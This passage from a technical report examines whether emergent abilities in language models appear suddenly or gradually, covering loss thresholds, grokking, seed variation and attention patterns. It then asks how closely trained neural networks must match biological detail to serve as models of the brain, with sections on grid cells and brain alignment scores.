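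More direct evidence comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 language models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss did about equally well on 12 sets of questions, even when one was large and the other was small but trained on more text.

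On eight of the sets, performance improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to improve. Du and colleagues found the same turning point for the exam questions when they used a continuous measure, the probability that the model gave to the right option.

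The Brier score behaved differently, for a reason that also matters for the LaMDA result. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones, so lower is better. On a question with four options, a model that gives all its probability to a random option scores 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, averaging 1.5. A model that gives every option a probability of 1/4 scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. Both models perform at chance, but the second has half the score. In the experiments by Du and colleagues, the Brier score improved before the turning point but was still no better than 0.75. A smooth improvement in the Brier score may therefore mean only that a model has become less confident in its guesses.

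Du and colleagues propose redefining an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with a higher loss and present in models with a lower loss. A threshold in loss implies a threshold in size if the amount of training text is fixed. Suppose the loss follows the scaling law

loss = L∞ + (N₀/N)^β

where L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model became, and N₀ and β are positive constants. A model reaches a loss of η when it has

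N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/β)

parameters. More or better training text lowers the loss at a given size, so smaller models can then cross the threshold. This helps explain why a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters outperformed GPT-3 on exam questions.

In these experiments, performance stays flat until the loss falls to 2.2, then climbs gradually rather than jumping. The value 2.2 is specific to this setup, because the loss depends on the training text and on how the model divides text into tokens.

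### Grokking

In the cases so far, researchers looked for gradual change in a model's outputs, but those who know a network's algorithm can also look for it inside the network. The best-known example involves grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later, often abruptly, starts to give correct answers to new ones. Grokking happens as a single network trains, not as networks get larger, but it raises the same question of whether a sudden change in behaviour reflects a sudden change inside the network.

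Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied small transformers that had learned modular addition. In their main example, the network added pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, with sums wrapping around at 113. They trained it on some of the 12,769 possible pairs and used the rest to test whether it had learned the rule.

The network solves the task with the "Clock" algorithm mentioned earlier, which turns numbers into rotations. A clock face does the same for addition with 12 hours. Nine o'clock is a turn of 270 degrees and five hours is a turn of 150 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, so the hand points to 2. The network uses sines and cosines to do this with 113 numbers:

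1. It represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b by cos(wb) and sin(wb). Here w is a frequency, equal to 2πk/113 for some whole number k.
2. It combines them to get the cosine and sine of the total rotation:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. It gives each possible answer c a score of

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

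The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because the rotation for c then exactly cancels the rotation for a + b. The network doesn't need a separate step to wrap the total around, since a full turn leaves the angle unchanged.

The network uses several frequencies and adds up the scores. With k = 1 alone, an answer that is wrong by one would score 0.998, so a tiny error in the calculation could give it the highest score. If we add the scores for k = 40, the right answer gets 2 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, which is off by three, gets 1.91. More frequencies can widen the gap.

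Nanda and colleagues found this algorithm in the network's weights and activations, then confirmed it by removing particular sine and cosine components. Knowing which components mattered also gave them progress measures, which track how far the algorithm has developed at each point in training. These measures divide training into three phases:

- **Memorisation:** the network learns the answers to its training examples.
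- **Circuit formation:** the mechanism that uses rotations gradually grows stronger.
- **Cleanup:** the network loses the components that stored memorised answers.

Accuracy on new examples jumps during cleanup. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the general mechanism is already in place by then, but interference from the memorised answers had been hiding it.

Gradual changes can produce the jump, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that for a new pair of numbers, the leftovers of memorisation add 5 points to a wrong answer, while the general mechanism adds points to the right one. As the general mechanism's contribution grows gradually from 0 to 4 points, the network keeps giving the wrong answer. If the leftovers' contribution then shrinks gradually from 5 points to 3, the network switches to the right answer as soon as that contribution falls below 4.

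Training often includes weight decay, which pulls every weight a little towards zero at each step. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) treats grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. The generalising circuit is more efficient, meaning it can produce equally strong outputs with smaller weights, so weight decay eventually favours it.

This case shows that new organisation need not appear suddenly. The network develops a compact algorithm that it lacked at the start, which is the kind of change that Krakauer and colleagues want to see, but it does so gradually. Someone who watched only the test accuracy would have dated the algorithm's appearance too late.

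Progress measures are useful only if researchers describe the network in suitable terms. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) gives an example, a transformer that learned modular multiplication. Earlier researchers had analysed such networks using the sine and cosine components that suit addition, and the networks seemed to use all of them, with no simple pattern. The paper shows that the algorithm is simple if numbers are replaced by their discrete logarithms. With remainders after dividing by 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, and its discrete logarithm is the exponent. Here 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5, the remainder when 2 × 6 = 12 is divided by 7. The network multiplies by adding these exponents as rotations, much as a slide rule multiplies by adding lengths.

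It isn't clear how often language models grok anything. They usually train on so much varied text that they cannot memorise it all first. Du and colleagues suggest that a model might still fit one kind of pattern, such as addition, long before it has fitted the rest of the text.

### The role of chance

A graph of performance against model size usually has one training run per size, because large models are expensive to train. Each run starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. A different seed can give a different result, so a jump in performance between two sizes might be partly luck.

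In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026, first released in 2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues tested this by training small transformers from hundreds of seeds. For one task, they trained networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many network sizes, one group of networks did well, another did badly, and few fell in between.

For example, suppose that a network scores 90% if it succeeds and 0% if it fails. Suppose also that the chance of success at four increasing sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The average score then rises steadily, from 18% to 36%, 54% and 72%, but the most common score is 0% at the first two sizes and 90% at the last two. A researcher who trains one network of each size will probably see a jump, and where it appears will depend on chance. In Zhao and colleagues' addition results, the most common score also jumped at a certain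 size, while the average score and the share of successful networks changed much more gradually.

The networks still formed two groups when the researchers scored them on a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer, so all-or-nothing marking did not produce the groups.

There was also one truly abrupt change with size. No network with fewer than three layers did well on the longer numbers, but some with three layers did. Zhao and colleagues interpret three layers as the minimum capacity for the task. Most networks succeeded only at larger sizes, so a graph with one run per size would have overestimated the minimum.

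The researchers found similar splits in two tasks that involve language. In the first, they took Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained language models, and replaced the weights in the final attention layer and output layer with random ones. They then continued training on mixtures of news and multiple-choice exam questions, repeating the process 80 times for each mixture. When 10% of the text was exam questions, the models with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups, one scoring near 0 and the other at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. All the models with 1.5 billion parameters scored around 25% or higher. The scores differed mainly because some models had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format and others hadn't, so we can learn little from these results about how models acquire knowledge.

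In the second task, networks learned to turn statements into questions by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. For "The dog that can swim has barked", the correct question is "Has the dog that can swim barked?" A network that always moved the first auxiliary verb would produce "Can the dog that swim has barked?" The questions in the training data fitted both rules. With six layers, most networks applied the correct rule every time and some applied the wrong rule every time. With three layers, they typically scored about 70%, which suggests they hadn't learned either rule consistently.

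### Learning where to attend

If one network has an ability and another of the same size lacks it, the two must differ internally. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for this difference in Pythia language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They had ten models of each size, trained with different random seeds, and copies of each model saved throughout training.

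In one task, the model saw a sequence, then the same sequence without its last item, and had to supply the missing item. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some of the smaller models never did. Models of the same size learned it at very different times, though larger models learned it earlier on average. In a typical run, the probability of the right token stayed close to zero and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Because this probability is continuous, all-or-nothing scoring did not cause the jump.

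When the jump occurred, some attention heads changed what they attended to. In the repetition task, one head went from spreading its attention almost evenly to attending to the previous token, and another began to attend to the token to be copied, much as in the induction circuit.

To test whether these changes caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues gave the same text to the first saved copy that had the ability and to the copy saved just before it. They recorded where the heads in the later copy attended and made the heads in the earlier copy attend to the same places, leaving everything else unchanged. Doing this for up to 16 heads gave the earlier copy most of the ability. Changing more heads had a larger effect, so the ability did not depend on a single head.

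The experiment shows that the earlier copy already had most of what it needed and was held back by where its heads attended. But the two copies were no more than 1,000 training steps apart, out of 143,000, so the result doesn't show that the same attention patterns would give the ability to a copy from much earlier in training. The researchers had also chosen the 16 heads by testing each one and keeping those that helped most.

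They used an artificial task to study why attention patterns are hard to learn. A network was given 16 random binary digits and had to produce 16 new ones. Each new digit was 1 if an odd number of three particular input digits were 1, and 0 otherwise (the XOR task extended to three inputs). Someone who knows two of the three digits can still only guess, because the third can always reverse the answer. Attending to only some of the right digits therefore barely improves a network's predictions, which helps explain why it makes no visible progress for a long time and then improves abruptly. The error on a single output digit fell suddenly when two attention heads jointly learned to attend to the digits it depended on.

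When Baherwani and colleagues pushed every attention head towards the right digits from the start, the network learned the task almost immediately. Giving networks more heads also helped, perhaps because each head can find a useful pattern independently. This may be one reason why larger language models acquire abilities earlier. But the Pythia models were all small and their tasks were simple, and the researchers leave open whether their findings apply to large models and more complex abilities.

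### Smooth and sudden at the same time

The loss of the Pythia models fell smoothly throughout training even though particular abilities jumped. Other researchers had already proposed a possible explanation, called the quantization model, in which a language model learns a very large number of separate skills, each abruptly. If a model learns 10,000 skills at different times and each one lowers the average loss by a ten-thousandth of the total improvement, the loss will seem to fall smoothly. Baherwani and colleagues think their results support this explanation.

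Averaging can also hide jumps within a single task. The Pythia models learned to complete different examples of the copying task at different times, although they used many of the same heads for them. Average performance over hundreds of examples would therefore rise more gradually than performance on any one example.

Whether a change looks sudden therefore depends on what the researcher measures:

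| Case | What changed gradually | What jumped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 doing arithmetic | Number of wrong tokens | Share of fully correct answers |
| Modular addition | Strength of the general mechanism | Accuracy on new examples |
| Addition of long numbers, many seeds | Share of networks that succeed | Most common score |
| Pythia models | Average loss on ordinary text | Probability of the right token in one example |

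In the first two rows, the parts change gradually while the whole changes abruptly. In the last row, a few attention heads change abruptly while the curve for the entire model is smooth, so there is no general rule that lower levels change smoothly and higher levels abruptly. The third row describes a population of networks, so it doesn't compare levels within a network.

### Predicting the jumps

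Researchers can now predict some of these jumps. If the probability of getting each token right improves smoothly as models grow, they can extend that curve to larger models and calculate when those models will start getting whole answers right. For this purpose, Schaeffer and colleagues recommend continuous measures, or very large tests if an all-or-nothing score is necessary. When results differ between random seeds, researchers can forecast only the chance that a model of a given size will succeed.

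The most precise forecast concerns the induction circuit. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the number of training steps before induction heads form is roughly

U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where B is the number of texts the model processes in each step and C is the length of each text in tokens. With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the number of texts reduces this to about 2,170 steps, but the model then needs 71 million tokens. Across models with between 50 million and 7 billion parameters, the correlation between predicted and observed values was 0.986. Adding the size of the model did not significantly improve the prediction.

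This seems to conflict with Baherwani and colleagues' Pythia results, where larger models learned to repeat sequences earlier and the timing varied widely between seeds. Aoyama and colleagues trained six configurations with three seeds each and found little variation between seeds. The results may differ because the studies measured different things. Aoyama and colleagues recorded when the best induction head began to attend to the right place, whereas Baherwani and colleagues recorded when a model's top prediction was right on a particular example. A correct prediction may require several heads to work together. Even in Aoyama and colleagues' experiments, correct predictions came slightly later than the attention pattern.

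All these forecasts required researchers to know what to look for. Nobody could have derived the turning point at a loss of 2.2 before some models had passed it, and the formula for induction heads came after years of research on that circuit. Progress measures for modular addition required a complete account of the algorithm, which researchers don't have for most abilities of large language models.

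Developers may also fail to test for an ability. People can give a language model any text they like, so some of its abilities remain unknown until a user asks for them. Ganguli and colleagues mention AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, whose players found that they could get it to discuss any subject. An ability discovered this way will seem sudden to the model's developers, even if it had been improving gradually over several generations of models.

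## How much biological detail can a useful comparison with the brain leave out?

So far in this report, a description of a network has only had to be true of that network. But some researchers also use trained networks as models of the brain, whose parts must then stand for something biological. Real neurons communicate in brief electrical pulses called spikes, and have branching shapes and complicated chemistry that artificial units lack. A model that included all of this would be about as hard to understand as a brain, so researchers need to decide which details they can leave out.

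### A condition for explanatory models

In 2011 the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed a two-part condition for distinguishing models that explain a phenomenon from models that only describe or predict it. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) quotes both parts. The model's variables must correspond to the components, activities and organisation of the mechanism that produces the phenomenon, and the dependencies between those variables must correspond to causal relations between the components. A table of past tides can predict the next high tide, but it doesn't explain the tide because nothing in it corresponds to the Moon's pull on the sea.

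Taken strictly, the condition seems to exclude every artificial network, because no unit is a neuron. Units pass on numbers rather than spikes, and a single unit can raise the activity of some units and lower that of others, while most neurons do only one or the other.

Some philosophers think the condition is wrong. Ross, in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, examines a mathematical model of why neurons with very different molecules fire in the same pattern. Such a model can explain what they have in common because it leaves the molecules out.

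In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) keep the condition but loosen the correspondence it requires. They first require a model to be runnable, meaning it must perform the task itself on new inputs of the kind the brain receives. The right level of detail is then the coarsest at which the model still works and predicts the brain's behaviour. Drugs and lack of oxygen affect a brain and a computer chip differently, but this doesn't matter if the aim is to explain how people recognise objects at a glance. A model with a single number for each brain area would leave out too much, because it almost certainly couldn't recognise anything from an image's pixels.

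A model can perform the task without being organized like the brain. The visual system works in several stages, but a network with one enormous hidden layer can approximate anything that a network with many layers computes. Cao and Yamins therefore add a second requirement about how researchers match the model's activity with the brain's.

### Other animals as the standard

Two monkeys don't have matching sets of neurons, yet neuroscientists treat both as having the same visual system. To compare them, researchers already need a rule for translating one monkey's neural activity into another's. Cao and Yamins propose using the same kind of rule to compare a model with a monkey. If the rule is a weighted sum, the activity of neuron T in one animal, for any image x, is

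T(x) = a₁S₁(x) + a₂S₂(x) + a₃S₃(x) + …

where S₁, S₂ and so on are neurons in the same area of the other animal, and the weights a₁, a₂ and so on stay the same for every image. For a model, the units of one layer take the place of the S neurons.

A weighted sum can match many neural responses, but not all of them. Suppose S₁ is 1 when an image contains a curve and 0 otherwise, and S₂ is the same for a straight edge. A neuron that counts how many of the two are present equals S₁ + S₂. A neuron that responds only when both are present computes AND, which no weighted sum of S₁ and S₂ can reproduce. Since each visual area applies non-linear steps like this one to the output of the area before it, a weighted sum should match corresponding areas in two animals better than it matches different areas. Recordings from monkeys support this. When researchers allow only weighted sums, the visual area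 V4 in one monkey resembles V4 in another monkey more than it resembles IT, a later area, in the same monkey.

Differences between animals also determine how accurate a model has to be. If one monkey's neurons predict another's with a correlation of 0.7, a model that also reaches 0.7 is as good a predictor as another monkey's neurons.

Cao and Yamins regard weighted sums as a first guess. In the retina, each neuron in one animal may have a close counterpart in another, so a stricter rule would be appropriate there. Even in IT, weighted sums are probably too loose. Many IT neurons respond mainly to faces, and a weighted sum could turn a population with many such neurons into one with few. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) look for the strictest type of rule that still maps real animals' brains onto one another accurately.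 They then apply it both from model to brain and from brain to model. Mapping from brain to model makes the test harder for a model that contains the brain's signals along with many that the brain lacks.

Comparing monkeys can't show whether a model may leave out spikes, though, because all monkeys have spiking neurons. Only the first requirement bears on that question. A model that performs the task without spikes shows that the task doesn't need them, but the brain's method still might. The mapping also compares recorded responses, whereas causal abstraction requires the effects of interventions to match. Even the best models can pass one comparison and fail another. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) found that top models predicted activity in human visual areas about as well as other people's brains did, but often failed to reproduce how the areas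 relate to one another.

Treating a species as one target can also hide differences between its members. Fan, in *How to Explain Degenerate Mechanisms*, warns that a model built from averages may fail to represent any individual. Suppose a neuron keeps a steady rhythm only if the strengths of two of its currents multiply to 4. One animal has strengths of 1 and 4, and another has 4 and 1. Both neurons work, but a neuron with the average strengths, 2.5 and 2.5, fails because they multiply to 6.25. Fan describes how some researchers avoid this problem by building a large population of models instead of a single typical one.

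A model that doesn't meet the relaxed condition may still be useful. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, conclude that current language models don't meet it as models of human language. Some linguists claim that nobody could learn grammar without built-in knowledge specific to language. A network that learns grammar without such knowledge counts against that claim, however little it resembles a brain. It shows one way the learning could happen, though children may learn differently.

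### Do harder tasks leave fewer solutions?

Developers usually train networks to recognise images or predict text, not to copy a brain, so any resemblance to brains should have an explanation. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) develops one that Yamins had earlier proposed with Cao, the contravariance principle. It holds that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it, and so the more likely any two successful systems are to work alike.

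For example, making the task harder for the two XOR networks from earlier, by also requiring OR from the same hidden layer, eliminates one of them as a solution. The original network can still produce OR, but the alternative can't, because its hidden layer doesn't distinguish (0, 0) from (1, 1).

Adding a demand to a task can never increase the number of solutions, but the remaining solutions may not be more alike. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) objects that the relevant measure is how different the solutions are, and that a few very different solutions vary more than many near-copies. For example, suppose one number describes each solution, and an easy task has the solutions 0, 4, 5, 6 and 10. The average distance between two of them is 4.4. If a harder version of the task leaves only 0 and 10, the average distance rises to 10. Logic alone therefore can't establish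 the principle, which is a claim about real tasks and networks.

*Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 3,400 recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry their internal state forward. The tasks were remembering the latest signal on several channels, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, generating waves, and tracking position from speed and direction. For each condition, the researchers trained 50 networks from different random weights until the networks reached the same level of error. The researchers made the tasks harder mainly by adding channels or dimensions, then compared the networks' weights and how their activity changed over time. They also doubled the length of the trials, or of the delay between pulses, to see whether the networks behaved alike in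 situations they had not been trained on.

| What increased | Activity over time | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| How much training reshaped the network's features | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Size of the network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Pressure towards fewer or simpler connections | More alike | More alike | More alike |

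The first row supports the principle for activity and contradicts it for weights. Reordering the units can't explain the difference in weights, because the researchers matched the units of each pair of networks as closely as possible before comparing weights. They suggest that harder tasks push networks further from their random starting weights, and so further from each other. A hard task may therefore be a reason to expect a network and a brain to share a process, but these results give no reason to expect similar wiring.

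Huang and colleagues' main measure captures how activity evolves over time. When they measured the representations themselves, the four factors did not have the same effects. Researchers who compare networks with brains usually compare representations, so the result from the main measure doesn't directly support those comparisons.

A harder task also doesn't guarantee a single mechanism. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports that networks trained on the same task and error measure learned several internal structures, although one part of the mechanism was largely the same across runs.

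Yamins and Nayebi give a mathematical argument. They call a ReLU unit "used" if its input is sometimes positive and sometimes negative during the task and later units depend on it. They measure a task's difficulty by the smallest number of used units a layer needs to perform it. Suppose a layer has 100 units and the task requires at least 60. If weighted sums (plus constants) exactly translate one network's activity into another's, in that layer and the next, then at least 60 of the 100 units must each have a single counterpart in the other network. This is because a ReLU has a kink where its input crosses zero. A weighted sum can rescale the kink but can't remove it, so the kinks in the two networks must line up.

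A second theorem shows that if networks with no redundant units match at their final layer, they almost always match at the earlier layers too. Nobody has established that brains or large artificial networks lack redundant units, though Yamins and Nayebi speculate that saving energy pushes brains in that direction. They also leave open whether training tends to produce the rare exceptions. Their conclusion that convergence is probably inevitable therefore depends on facts that nobody has measured yet. Large networks became more alike in Huang and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that networks with redundant units can converge too.

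Based on this principle, Yamins and Nayebi recommend using hard, natural tasks in experiments. Neuroscientists often simplify a task until they can control everything about it, but a simple task may have many solutions that tell them little about the brain.

### Details that constrain and details that serve

The task and the network's design limit the possible solutions, and Whittington and Dorrell (2026) argue in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* that a few biological details do too. They distinguish details that constrain which algorithms a brain can use from details that support whatever algorithm it has. In a computer, for example, limited memory rules out some programs, whereas the chemical treatment of the silicon is essential but would support any program equally well.

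Neurons in the brain have several overlapping kinds of ion channel, the pores that carry their electrical currents, and this overlap helps them work at different temperatures. Whittington and Dorrell classify this as service. Their main examples of constraints are that a neuron's firing rate can't be negative and that firing and strong connections use energy.

They argue that such constraints matter even when the algorithm stays the same, because the constraints break symmetries. A symmetry here is a change to individual neurons that doesn't change the overall computation.

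- **Scale:** if every neuron in a layer fires twice as much and its outgoing connections are half as strong, the next layer receives the same input. Energy costs remove this freedom. Suppose activity times connection strength has to equal 4, and the cost is the sum of their squares. Activity of 1 and strength of 4 cost 17, while 2 and 2 cost only 8.
- **Rotation:** two neurons can carry two variables separately or as two mixtures, and a later layer that adds up weighted inputs can read either code. The requirement that firing can't be negative makes one of the codes cheaper.
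- **Permutation:** swapping two neurons along with all their connections changes nothing in a list of units, but neurons have positions. Suppose neuron A connects to B, and C to D, and the four sit in a row one step apart. In the order A, B, C, D the connections have a total length of 2. In the order A, C, B, D the total is 4. Short wiring therefore favours putting connected neurons together, and genetically distinct cell types also prevent free swapping.

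This bears on an ambiguity in the XOR network, where "OR minus AND" and "count minus twice the excess" described the same hidden state in different coordinates. If one set of coordinates takes fewer biological resources to implement, an investigator has a reason to expect neurons to follow it.

### Two neurons and two variables

A small calculation shows how the rotation symmetry breaks. Suppose an animal must track two independent variables, u and v, each equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. It has two neurons, whose firing rates can't go below 0.

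1. With one variable per neuron, the lowest value either neuron has to carry is −1. Adding 1 fixes this, so the neurons fire at u + 1 and v + 1. Both variables average 0, so each neuron's mean activity is 1.
2. A code rotated by 45 degrees uses the mixtures (u + v)/√2 and (v − u)/√2. The first mixture is lowest when u and v are both −1, where it equals −2/√2, or about −1.41. The second is equally low when u is 1 and v is −1.
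3. Each mixture therefore needs 1.41 added to it, and each neuron's mean activity is 1.41.

The two codes carry the same information and have the same variance, 1/3 per neuron, but the rotated code needs 41% more firing. If energy use depends on the square of the activity, the gap is wider, because the average squared activity per neuron is 1.33 for the separate code and 2.33 for the rotated one.

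The mixed code's disadvantage comes from the corners of the square, where both variables are extreme at once. If (u, v) always lies within a disc of radius 1, neither code has an advantage, because the disc extends the same distance in every direction, so every rotated code has a lowest value of −1 and needs 1 added. If the combinations instead fill a diamond, where the sizes of u and v never add up to more than 1, the mixed code needs less added.

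| Combinations of u and v that occur | Mean activity, one variable per neuron | Mean activity, rotated by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 | 1.41 |
| Disc | 1 | 1 |
| Diamond | 1 | 0.71 |

Whittington and Dorrell say that non-negative firing and the need to save energy give each neuron a single job only when the inputs have enough "square-ness". They use the same condition to explain why some neurons that map an animal's surroundings shift their firing patterns towards rewards. The values of OR and AND in the XOR network also fail to fill a square, because AND is never 1 when OR is 0. The argument therefore doesn't guarantee that each would get its own unit.

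When the condition holds, a single neuron can reveal something about the algorithm that is unclear from the activity of the whole population. Limiting energy use can also change the algorithm itself. Whittington and Dorrell discuss a version of XOR with a third input whose value differs between cases where the answer is 1 and cases where it is 0. When the difference is large, a trained network uses the third input directly and needs two hidden units. When the difference is small, the network does not use it and needs four units, one for each combination of x and y. Amplifying a difference of 0.1 tenfold, to produce an output difference of 1, takes strong connections. The researchers who devised the task had explained the switch by how quickly networks learn each method. Whittington and Dorrell show that limiting energy use can also cause it.

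Whittington and Dorrell's broader claim is less secure. They suggest that spikes, dendrites (a neuron's input branches), ion channels and the rules by which connections change have little effect on the choice of algorithm in most known cases, but they offer this list reluctantly and mention exceptions, such as neurons that use the exact timing of their spikes. They admit that their thesis is "a long way from substantiated", particularly for vision, where nobody knows the algorithm and so nobody can show that a detail merely serves it.

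### Can one unit stand for one neuron?

In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), Beniaguev, Segev and London tested how much a standard artificial unit leaves out. They trained artificial networks to reproduce, to the nearest millisecond, the output of a detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell, a common type of neuron in the cortex. The networks needed five to eight layers.

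Much of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, molecules that let nearby inputs on a dendrite strengthen one another's effect when they arrive together. When the researchers removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

This is strong evidence against treating one unit as a full substitute for one neuron. Cao and Yamins, writing in the same year, already called the simple unit provisional. They say that if neuroscientists establish a better description of a neuron, modellers can replace the old one with it and compare models with brains as before. This keeps their condition intact, but it doesn't protect the results researchers have obtained with simple units. They accept that models built from such units are wrong to the extent that the units are, and add that the same error affects many analyses of experimental data.

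A better defence of existing models is that they rarely try to predict each spike. A neuron's exact output may be complicated while its average firing rate, over the fraction of a second it takes to recognise an object, stays close to a simple function of its inputs. The simulation study doesn't settle whether this is so, because it had the stricter target of predicting individual spikes. It also doesn't rule out building a brain from simple units, since the networks that imitated the neuron were made of them. But it does suggest that a neuron sometimes corresponds to a small circuit of these units rather than to a single one. To find out whether this matters for a given behaviour, researchers could build one model with simple units and another with elaborate ones, and compare how well they predict new neural recordings and behavioural errors.

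### Grid cells and the choices behind them

A grid cell is a neuron that fires when an animal is at any of many places arranged in a regular hexagonal pattern. Neuroscientists think grid cells help with path integration, which is keeping track of position by adding up one's own movements. In 2018 researchers reported similar units in neural networks trained on path integration, which seemed to show that the task explains the pattern.

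Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) challenged this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*. They trained more than 11,000 networks on path integration with many different settings. Nearly 90% learned the task, but only about 10% of those developed grid-like units. *Grid cells and their potential application in AI* (2022) explains that the pattern depended on specific settings and on a training target called a difference of Gaussians. With this target, the network has to produce the activity of artificial place cells, modelled on neurons that fire at one location. Each cell's activity over space is shaped like a narrow bump minus a wider one. A researcher who already wanted grid cells could choose this target, and the widths of its bumps, because they produced grid cells.

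Li, Deng and Wang had found earlier signs of the problem in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020). They obtained grid cells in navigating networks "under a proper setting of training parameters", but they also found grid-like behaviour in networks trained on tasks unrelated to space. If the pattern appears without navigation, finding it in a network is weak evidence that navigation produced it.

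A supporter of the contravariance principle could answer that tracking a position in an empty box is too easy to force a single solution. That may be right, but if "too easy" just means that the networks reached different solutions, no result could count against the principle. The supporter needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the outcome. Yamins and Nayebi's count of required units is a candidate, but they have not calculated it for real tasks.

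One can also reply while accepting that the task alone is not enough. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026) reviews theories of what grid cells are for and describes several models that produce grid cells from general requirements. A network required only to encode position efficiently develops hexagonal patterns that point in different directions. If it must also update that code during movement, the patterns line up, as they do within a group of grid cells in the brain. Whittington and Dorrell similarly derive the hexagonal pattern from the structure of the task, non-negative firing and limited energy.

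These models are compatible with the 2022 results, since most ways of training a network on path integration could fail to produce grid cells while a few principled ones succeed. The successful settings should be ones that someone would have a reason to choose without knowing about grid cells. Non-negative firing meets this standard because it holds for every neuron. The width of an artificial place cell's bump meets it only if it comes from recordings of real place cells.

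The successful models still differ from the brain. Some grid cells in animals respond to both position and direction, and neuroscientists' hand-built models use such cells to shift the represented position as the animal moves. According to the 2026 review, no trained network has been reported to integrate its path this way. Whittington and Dorrell count these cells among the evidence for how the brain integrates paths, so a network could reproduce the hexagonal pattern and still use a different method from the brain's.

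## Does predicting brain activity show that a network works like the brain?

Researchers usually compare networks with brains using a brain alignment score, rather than a pattern as distinctive as a grid cell's hexagons. They record a brain's responses to many pictures or sentences, run a network on the same material, and calculate how well the network's internal activity predicts or resembles the recordings. Some networks now score about as highly as another brain does, but researchers disagree about what that means.

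### Two ways to calculate a score

One method, linear prediction, relies on the weighted sums described in the last section. For a monkey looking at photographs, it has five steps:

1. Show the monkey each photograph several times and average each neuron's responses.
2. Run the network on the same photographs and record the activity of one layer.
3. Using some of the photographs, find the weighted sum of the layer's units that best matches one neuron.
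4. Use those weights to predict the neuron's responses to the remaining photographs, and correlate the predictions with the recordings.
5. Do this for every neuron and take the median as the layer's score.

Researchers repeat this for other layers to find the one that best matches a brain area. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* did this with a network trained to classify objects. Layers in the first half of the network predicted V4 better than later layers did, and the later layers were better at predicting IT, a later visual area. After correction for noise, the best layers reached correlations of 0.95 for V4 and 0.88 for IT.

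The other common method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), compares distances between stimuli. For every pair of pictures, a researcher calculates how much the brain's two activity patterns differ, often as 1 minus their correlation. The researcher does the same for a network layer and then correlates the two lists of distances. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Pair of pictures | Distance in the brain | Distance in the network |
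|---|---|---|
| Dog and cat | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Dog and car | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Cat and car | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The two columns have a correlation of 0.998, so the network gets an almost perfect score even though all its distances are smaller. As *Representational geometry* points out, this method doesn't require working out which unit corresponds to which neuron.

Linear prediction and RSA can score the same layer differently. Suppose a layer has 99 units that respond to colour and one that responds to shape, while a brain area responds only to shape. Linear prediction can give the shape unit a large weight and the others zero weight, so the layer may score perfectly. In RSA, the layer's distances would mostly reflect differences in colour, so its score would be low.

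### Correcting for noise

A neuron responds a little differently each time an animal sees the same picture, and no model can predict this random variation. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, the highest score any model could reach with the available recordings, and divide the raw score by it. A raw correlation of 0.42 with a ceiling of 0.60 gives a corrected score of 0.42/0.60 = 0.70.

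*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) calculates the ceiling from two correlations. One measures how well a neuron's responses agree across repeated trials, and the other measures how consistent the fitted predictions are. If these are 0.45 and 0.80, the ceiling is √(0.45 × 0.80) = 0.60.

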